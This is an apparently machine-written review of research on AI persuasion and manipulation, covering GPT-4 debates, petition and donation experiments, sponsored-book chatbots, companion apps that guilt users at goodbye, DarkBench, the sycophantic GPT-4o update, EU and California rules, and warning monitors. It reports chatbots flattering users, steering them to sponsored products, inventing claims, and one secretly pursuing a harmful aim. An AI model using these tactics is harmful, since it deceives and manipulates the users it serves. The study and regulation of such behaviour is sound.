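*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 participants debated a set topic online against either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent by about 81%, compared with a human opponent who had none. If 30% of people would have moved towards the human opponent, that increase means about 44% would have moved towards GPT-4. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over people could have been due to chance.

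### What made the models persuasive

The British experiments on political issues were large enough to separate several causes of persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

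The table gives the gain from each change, in points on the 100-point scale. The starting figures are from Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Training the model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Training for persuasion, in openly available Llama models | 2.3, from 7.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3, from 8.3 |
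| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4, from 8.5 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so their difference comes from what OpenAI did after the initial training. To make a model more persuasive, the researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The first model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no clear effect.

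Some instructions based on psychology did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Two of these were moral reframing, which puts a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens and exchanges experiences. The instruction to use facts did best, and across the experiments persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional checkable claim.

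Hackenburg and colleagues also found that more persuasive settings made the models' claims less accurate. Automatic checks, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting. Conversations with the combined settings contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. The number of false claims per conversation therefore rose from about one to between six and seven.

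The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling a Llama model to make up information led it to make slightly more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, a model that has to produce many claims runs out of good ones and starts adding false ones. This is a reason to give the clinic's chatbot a checked set of facts about the inhaler and have it say when a question goes beyond them.

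### Debaters, canvassers and typing speed

Earlier AI systems had no general advantage over people. Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 experiments, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and people were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing intentions. By 2026 this had changed. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared frontier models with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions, with cash prizes for the best. The models beat ordinary survey participants by 8.2 points, professional fundraisers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the questions and done about eight hours of paid research.

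The models' main advantage was speed. They answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and they only tied with debaters who had since practised against the AI. The restriction mostly lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. It also made people feel less understood, so the drop in claims may not explain the whole difference.

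Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether they thought their partner had lied.

Follow-ups found that most of the change in opinion faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. An operator who wants someone to act on an argument should therefore let them act soon after the conversation.

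### Petitions and donations

None of these results show what people do once they agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, using real petitions on causes such as protecting trees and changing the voting system. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate page, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and clicked to sign. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

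In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. It also raised donations to the group behind the petition by an average of 8 pence, out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. In the second experiment, with 9,950 people, it raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

Average support for the petitions rose along with signatures, but the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither figure is conclusive. With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and since all eight produced similar numbers of signatures, there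 was little variation to predict.

The results for individual strategies are better evidence. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

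This may be because the two effects occurred in different people. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among participants who hadn't supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had. People who have long wanted to protect trees don't need more facts about them, but may never have had a petition to sign. Similarly, a patient who already believes her inhaler helps probably needs help planning when to use it more than further persuasion.

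The last of the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human persuaders measured charitable donations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years tried to persuade people to donate to the charity. The 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, which is a different use of facts from arguing that a cause is important.

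The canvassers had to type every message and couldn't paste in prepared text, so they might do better face to face. The effect didn't last. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than the control group. The experiment tested only one model and one strategy, so it can't show whether the conversations that change the most opinions also raise the most money.

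A pilot by Feng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, used group pressure instead of one persuader. Each of 29 participants discussed donating with five AI characters. Average donations, which came out of participants' own payment, rose from $0.23 to $1.04 when the characters shared the participant's age, gender, ethnicity and occupation, and from $0.16 to $0.38 when they didn't. Participants with matching characters also felt more strongly that donating was normal and expected. However, the pilot had no group without the characters, and being asked a second time may have raised donations by itself. Several participants said they had felt pressured.

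### Books, shampoo and votes

In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 American readers chose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored and promoted them in different ways.

| How people chose | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search results with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
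| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Since a fifth of the books were sponsored, people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. Putting a book first, which might work like a weak default, made little difference in either format, but what the chatbot wrote about the books made a large difference.

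Salvi and colleagues labelled the persuasive messages with 11 strategies. The model praised nearly every sponsored book, so praise couldn't explain why some conversations succeeded and others didn't. The best predictors of success were faint criticisms of the other books and short, flat descriptions of them. The model chose its strategies in response to each customer, so their link with success may partly reflect which customers were easier to persuade.

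Attitudes were again a poor guide to behaviour. People who used a chatbot were more satisfied than people who searched, even if the chatbot barely affected their choice. But they were no more confident that the book suited them, and no more likely to expect to read it. Afterwards everyone could swap the book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the groups. Persuasion changed which book people took without making them value it more. Because the books were free, the experiment doesn't show how many people would have paid for one.

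*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also measured choices between products, and measured them again later. The researchers assigned 576 Americans to a talking avatar, a text chatbot or no conversation. The avatar was a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg or the actor Emma Watson, or an ordinary woman. Before and after, participants picked one product from each of four pairs, such as two shampoos at the same price. The score was the number of times they picked the product with less packaging.

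| Condition | Extra low-packaging choices, out of 4 | Change in green attitudes, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61 | 0.22 (uncertain) |
| Emma Watson | 0.48 | 0.14 (uncertain) |
| Ordinary woman | 0.40 | 0.06 (uncertain) |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 (uncertain) |

All figures are differences from the group that had no conversation. The attitude scores would not have predicted the choices well, since the ordinary woman changed choices almost as much as the whale but hardly changed attitudes. Willingness to donate to a climate cause didn't clearly rise in any group. Nobody bought or received the products, so participants gave up nothing by picking the greener shampoo.

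The text chatbot was instructed to hold an ordinary conversation about sustainability and give figures mostly on request, whereas those in the political experiments quickly supplied many facts. Its failure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their finding that text can be very effective. The avatars differed from the text chatbot in having a face, a voice and spoken replies, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

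About two months later, 287 participants repeated the task before having another conversation. Only the whale's group still chose clearly more low-packaging products than the group with no conversation, by 0.66 out of 4, and it was not clearly ahead of the other avatars' groups. Some participants had had a second session with the same character in between, so the result doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. Software that sorted the dialogue into 40 persuasion techniques found that the whale stood out for speaking from personal experience, in 55% of the passages analysed. Nobody had checked the software's labels against those of human coders, and the whale differed from the other avatars in many ways besides its testimony.

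*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election. Scientific American reports that in the American experiment, with more than 2,000 adults, the conversation moved preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by a couple of points out of 100. The researchers also analysed voting likelihood and vote choice, but because ballots are secret, they had to rely on participants' own reports of how they voted.

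### Does it help to know the person?

A persuader who knows that someone is 60, religious and conservative can choose arguments to suit that person. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. Vonschallen and colleagues cite evidence that messages adapted to people's personality, politics or moral values are more influential. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated political messages that matched their ideology as more persuasive and were willing to give more to the politicians who used them. The debate experiment with GPT-4 also suggests that personalization helps.

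The largest experiments, however, found that personalization added only 0.4 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three methods, which included putting people's own explanations of their views in the instructions and training models on personal data. No method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

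Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares. The debate experiment's headline result compares GPT-4 with personal details to a human without them, so it combines the effect of the details with the effect of the model. The political-message study tests whether liberals prefer liberal messages to conservative ones, but a mismatched message may just be a bad one, and a good general message might do as well as a matched one. The British experiments compare the same kind of chatbot with and without personal information, and this comparison is the closest to the decision an operator has to make.

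They also add personal details to a conversation that already adapts to what the person says. Once a patient has written that she is worried about her bones, telling the chatbot her age and how she votes adds little. In the book experiment, connecting a book to the reader's stated tastes was one of the better predictors of success, and the chatbot could learn those tastes by asking.

An operator who wants to change someone's opinion therefore has little reason to collect a demographic or political profile. Personal information may be more useful for planning an action, because a coaching system that has a user's night-shift schedule can avoid suggesting a walk at the wrong hour. None of these experiments tested that, but in the Fitbit trial, prompts matched to a survey of people's obstacles did no better than random ones.

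### People who could close the chat

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were paid, and the researchers have some answers to the objection that this makes the results unrealistic. In the 2025 experiments, people could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they averaged seven, which suggests they were interested. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, the models' advantage was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups. The small effect that remained months later is also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

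These points concern people who had already agreed to spend time on a survey, unlike somebody who gets a message from a charity while cooking dinner. In the 2026 policy experiments, the typical conversation took 14 minutes, and in *Whale You Go Green?* participants had to talk to their chatbot for at least five minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in getting people to act may be reaching them and holding their attention, more than finding the right technique.

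Suppose a charity writes to 10,000 people and invites them to chat about a petition. Three hundred open the chat and 100 stay to the end. If the conversation raises signing by 20 percentage points among those 100, the charity gains 20 signatures. If a clearer link to the petition in the original message instead raised signing by half a percentage point among all 10,000, the charity would gain 50.

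The calculation could also come out better for the chatbot. People who accept the invitation probably already support the cause, and in the petition experiments the people whom conversation moved to sign were supporters. A paid sample contains many people who would never have opened the chat, so it might underestimate the effect on those who do. The charity could find out by randomly choosing who gets the invitation and who gets only the link. It would then have to compare signatures among everyone it wrote to, including those who never replied, because the chatbot's effect includes losing people before the conversation starts.

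## Patterns that work against the user

Lockton and colleagues put 14 of the patterns in their catalogue under the Machiavellian lens. They write in the lens's introduction that these patterns share an "end justifies the means" approach, and that companies commonly use them even though people will often consider them unethical.

### The case for and against the Machiavellian lens

Several cards show companies making a product worse or a customer more anxious. The Antifeatures & crippleware card gives the example of Sony's 60-minute MiniDiscs, which were identical to the 74-minute ones except for code that blocked the extra space. The Worry resolution card describes a 1921 Listerine advertisement that allegedly introduced the word "halitosis" so that people would worry about their breath and buy the solution. The question on the First one free card is whether the designer can give away something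 that gets people "interested or addicted".

One reason to print patterns that work against the user is that designers will meet them at work and can more easily object to a pattern that has a name. Leaving them out wouldn't keep them from companies that already use them. Some also have harmless uses. The example for Bundling is crushing a dog's pills into peanut butter, and "I cut, you choose" is a fair way to share a cake.

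The objections to including these patterns in Lockton's catalogue are mostly about the card format. The Degrading performance card has the same kind of "Can you" question as the Simplicity card, so it prompts designers to make a product worse until users comply, but not to consider whether they should. The ethical warning is on the introduction card, which designers who pick cards by their pictures may never read.

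Putting doubtful patterns in a separate lens may also make the rest of the pack look safer than it is. The Tunnelling & wizards card, in the Interaction lens, shows an installer designed to get people to accept irrelevant software. The Similarity card, in the Perceptual lens, shows paid links on Microsoft's Bing that look very like the real search results. Printing the doubtful patterns seems reasonable, but a separate lens doesn't help a designer recognise harmful uses of the others. A question on every card about who might lose out would be more useful.

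### The naming of dark patterns

In 2010, the year Lockton's cards came out, the British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" for an interface design that steers or tricks users into choices against their own interest. Brignull collected examples on a website to warn people and embarrass the companies responsible. In a "roach motel", for instance, a subscription is easy to start and hard to cancel. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) cites a 2010 paper by Conti and Sobiesk that studied such designs before the term became popular. Many designers now say "deceptive patterns" instead.

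A study of 240 popular mobile apps found at least one dark pattern in 95% of them, and an average of more than seven per app (cited in *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published an experiment in 2021 that measured how much such designs change what people agree to buy. They hid it at the end of a privacy survey whose main questions were decoys, according to deceptive.design's *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined*. They then offered participants a data protection and identity theft plan, which participants believed would cost them money after a free period. The control group could simply accept or decline. The mild version marked the "accept" button as recommended and required extra steps to decline. The aggressive version added more screens and made people wait before they could refuse.

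Strahilevitz's slides, on the website of California's privacy agency, CPPA (2022), give the results.

| Version of the offer | Accepted | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because leaving is also a way to refuse. The difference between 42% and 37% implies that about 12% of the aggressive group left before the end. A company that counted only completed forms would overestimate how well the design worked.

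Nobody paid for the plan, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have cancelled after the first bill. The mild version may be more worrying. It more than doubled acceptance without the anger that the aggressive version provoked, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) notes that less educated people were more susceptible to it.

### A test for manipulation

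Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, distinguish persuasion, which can work through reasons that people consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which exploits weaknesses in how they make judgements and often hides what the persuader wants. An operator can turn this distinction into four questions about a message:

1. Is everything it states or implies true?
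2. Would it still work if users knew who wanted the outcome and why the chatbot put it this way?
3. Can users say no as easily as yes, and does the chatbot then drop the subject?
4. Would users be content with the result a week later?

A no to question 1 means the message is deceptive, and the operator should remove it. A no to any of the others is a reason to change the message. Operators can test questions 2 and 4 by adding the explanation for a random half of users and seeing whether fewer agree, then asking everyone about the decision a week later.

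Lockton's Scarcity card shows how one pattern can be honest or deceptive. Retailers often announce that "everything must go" and then stay open, but the shop in the picture really did close. A hotel's chatbot would use the same pattern if it told a customer, "There are only two rooms left at this price," and that claim could also be true or false.

| Question | The booking system shows two rooms | The chatbot made up the number |
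|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes | No |
| Would it work if she knew the reason? | Yes, because she'd want to know | No, because nothing is running out |
| Can she easily say no? | Yes, though she has less time to decide | She can, but she wrongly thinks waiting will cost her |
| Is she content a week later? | Probably | Not if she sees the same offer still open |

Some cases fall in between. The hotel may have given the booking site two rooms to sell while it has forty empty ones. The message is then literally true but implies something false, and the chatbot could correct it by adding "through this site".

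Some influence also passes question 2 when it shouldn't. People who play slot machines know that the machines are built to take their money, but they play anyway. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most of the effect remained despite warnings and "Sponsored" labels. Question 4 is meant to catch such cases, although someone may regret a decision only because they were unlucky.

Emotion isn't a reliable sign of manipulation. A clinic's chatbot may frighten a patient by describing what can happen if she stops using her inhaler. If it describes the risk accurately, her fear is relevant to her decision. The chatbot would be manipulating her if it used the same fear to sell her a more expensive inhaler that works no better.

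Question 3 leads to the wrong answer when people have asked for an obstacle. A gambler who tells a bank's chatbot to refuse payments to betting sites wants that block to be hard to lift at midnight, so the choice to examine is the one he made when he set it up.

Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, but *The Siren Song of LLMs* points out that training an LLM can also produce manipulative replies that nobody intended. The four questions still apply, because they concern the message and its effects rather than anyone's intentions.

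### How a chatbot can work against its user

| Form | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt at goodbye | "You're leaving already?" | Users don't want to be rude |
| Curiosity at goodbye | "Before you go, I have something to tell you." | Users want to know what it is |
| Flattery | "What a brilliant plan!", about a bad one | People like approval and may mistake it for advice |
| Steering | Asked to compare phones, it dwells on the faults of its operator's rivals | Users can't see what it left out |
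| Invented urgency | "This price ends at midnight", when it doesn't | People fear missing a bargain |
| Unpredictable rewards | A companion sends a new picture after some conversations but not others | The next conversation might bring one |

The last form corresponds to Lockton's Unpredictable reinforcement card, which shows a coin-pusher machine in an arcade. An LLM's replies are somewhat unpredictable, so users may come back for an occasional delightful answer even if the operator hasn't planned any rewards. The experiments below don't test this.

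*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) explains why dark patterns in chatbots are harder to spot than a misleading button. A dark pattern on a screen is usually fixed, so anyone can photograph it and complain. A chatbot can produce one for a single user, adapt it to what that user has just written, and surround it with useful advice. The paper cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that the chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. In another experiment, people who noticed still often chose the promoted option.

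### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or support from an AI character, and most earn more if people stay longer. Users often say goodbye instead of just closing the app, which signals exactly when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three chat datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

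De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
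| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and 31% with Flourish included, but the paper's abstract gives 37% for all 1,200 farewells. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt and, in role-play, physically holding the user back.

De Freitas and colleagues take the result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, as a sign that a company's aims shape its chatbot. That is plausible, but the audit can't show what caused the behaviour. Users create Character.ai's characters, so a clingy reply could come from the operator's instructions, the character's author or a model that learned romantic dialogue from fiction.

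They then tested whether the messages work. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each person talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, sent a ready-made farewell and got one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care…" (control) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
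| "You're leaving already?…" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "…before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues report increases of up to 14 times. The multiple is large mainly because the control group sent almost nothing. The most effective message kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

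In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the curiosity message raised curiosity by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale but made no clear difference to enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't need a long relationship. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued. In 75% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% people were polite about it.

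The control reply ends the conversation, while the others call for an answer, so some of the extra messages may come from ordinary turn-taking. A neutral question, such as "Shall I remember this for next time?", would have made a better control. Participants were also paid and told when to say goodbye, so the study may not predict what people do when they need to leave.

In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the grabbed arm, 70 after the claim to need the user, and 43 after the curiosity message. People rated the curiosity message as more manipulative than the neutral one, but it didn't make them want to leave the app or complain. An operator that watched only for complaints would keep the message that held people longest. However, people were rating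 their intentions about an imaginary app, and the study didn't follow anyone to see whether they came back.

### DarkBench and newer tests

Kran and colleagues built DarkBench to compare language models. They wrote prompts likely to draw out six kinds of behaviour, then used LLMs to write more, for a total of 660 prompts. They gave each prompt once to 14 models, and three of those models also judged all the replies.

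| Category | What counts | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52% to 94% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% | 41% to 97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or criminal advice, for example | 55% | 15% to 86% |
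| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that it is a person | 35% | 1% to 76% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its developer's products | 29% | 1% to 64% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1% to 32% |

Overall, 48% of the replies contained the behaviour that the prompt was written to provoke. Ordinary users would see it less often. Harmful generation is a different problem from manipulation, since the user may have asked for criminal advice.

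The overall rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that training choices matter. A test of replies can't show what developers intended, so it doesn't support the abstract's claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't describe the chatbots people use in late 2026.

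Later tests address some of these limits. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) tested whether models can recognise manipulative text across seven kinds of harm. Scores ranged from 65.2% to 89.7%, and the models were consistently weak at spotting text that undermines people's autonomy. Benchmarks that use LLM judges may therefore miss the subtler cases. ImpactBench, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, simulates whole conversations and estimates what happens to the user, instead of judging single replies.

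### The flattering GPT-4o update

DarkBench reported a low rate of sycophancy, with GPT-4o at 16%. A few weeks after the benchmark appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT in late April 2025. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot praised absurd business ideas and encouraged people who described delusions or said they had stopped taking their medication. The company began restoring the previous version within days.

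In its account of what went wrong, published in early May, OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal, which can favour agreeable replies, had weakened the one that had been limiting flattery. The model's memory of earlier conversations may also have contributed in some cases.

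OpenAI had not chosen flattery as a feature. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released it. OpenAI has since said it treats such problems as grounds for stopping a launch.

The users' ratings measured the wrong thing. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to "What a brilliant plan!" is rating how the reply feels, and may think differently after losing money on the plan. To train on answers to question 4 of the test, a company would have to ask people again later, which is slower and would produce far fewer ratings.

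### Laws in force and proposed

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

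The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, are not binding. Under them, the ban exempts lawful persuasion, which is open and respects people's autonomy, but covers manipulation that a system has learned from its training data or from human ratings without anyone intending it. A company therefore couldn't defend an update like GPT-4o's just by saying it was an accident. The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. Keeping someone for another 82 seconds would hardly qualify, but the guidelines also take cumulative effects into account, and a companion that did so every night might eventually make its user lose a lot of sleep.

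The proposed Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would cover less serious cases. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit any trader from running an online interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The existing ban in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms. The new law would forbid ten practices in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) also lists false claims that a product is almost sold out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports a ban on selling minors loot boxes,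 which are game purchases with unpredictable contents.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". This is especially relevant to companion apps, which could therefore break the law by manipulating someone into staying, even if she bought nothing.

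The rules on addictive features are weaker. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain AI interactions. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on a leaked draft, describes the AI interactions as systems that use simulated relationships to prolong a conversation. Companies would mostly have to let users switch such features off. The Commission considered but rejected turning them off by default, partly because it would disrupt businesses. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users and could repeat the experience of cookie banners. Research on defaults supports the objection, since many people will never change the setting.

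Lawyers also disagree about who would count as vulnerable. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But the draft refers to circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that ordinary loneliness or exhaustion can also change how people respond to pressure. A typical user of a companion app may be lonely but not meet the legal standard.

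None of this is law yet. Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the act enters into force. A separate proposal, the KIDS Act, deals with children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

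California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind any user they know is a minor to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

An early version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The law also has no specific rule against pleading with someone who says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues' participants talked to Jessie for 15 minutes, so a reminder after three hours would have made no difference to them.

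### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also write rules for their models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to steer users to serve the models' own agenda, including through psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. They also tell models not to be sycophantic or pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is similar but says more about engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because they get something of value from the conversation and not because they feel compelled to. Claude shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses, and should appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning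 sign, which is close to question 2. Operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't have it manipulate them against their own interests, for example with false urgency.

These rules forbid most of the forms in the table of examples, but a model may not follow them. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering update. The rules also don't bind an operator that builds a companion on another company's model.

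### Warning users during a conversation

Separate software can also monitor the conversation and warn the user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested this with AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog in the browser that checks for five kinds of dark pattern. Their 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use such patterns. One group had no help. The others got either a briefing beforehand or warnings as the patterns occurred, and half the people in each of these groups had to write a response.

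People without help followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, while those who got simple warnings at the time followed 53.7%. The other three versions of the dog produced no clear improvement over having no help. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects, and it doesn't show that making people write a response is worse than a simple warning.

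Participants could also flag suspicious messages themselves, but 80% never did. Participants flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. The warnings reduced compliance without making people flag more, so measuring only whether people recognised manipulation would have missed the benefit.

Smith and colleagues' system, DISARM, gives more explanation. It interrupts the conversation with a notice, labels manipulative messages, and lets users open a label to see the wording, the tactic and the chatbot's possible aim. An earlier version showed a running list of everything detected in a side panel, but volunteers found it overwhelming and rarely used it. In the main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an LLM that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. With DISARM, their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim.

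The experiment measured people's beliefs but not what they did with the advice. Every chatbot in it was manipulative, so it can't show whether the warnings would make people distrust an honest one. Suppose one reply in 100 is manipulative, and a monitor catches nine in ten of these but also flags 5% of honest replies. In 1,000 replies, the monitor would give nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones. Users would soon learn to ignore it, and research cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people get used to repeated warnings.

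A monitor could show fewer false warnings by waiting for several signs of the same tactic, but by then the user might have followed the advice. It could instead report to the operator or a regulator, who could check the flagged replies before deciding whether to change the chatbot. That would suit the curiosity message in the companion apps, because users seldom complain about it and an operator could remove it for everyone at once.

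## Whether more persuasive features produce more change

An app with reminders, praise, a progress chart and a cartoon guide may help people even if the praise contributes nothing. A trial that compares the whole app with no app can show that it works, but not which features are responsible. Researchers have mostly studied this by counting the features in many apps and checking whether apps with more features get better results.

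### Counting successful studies

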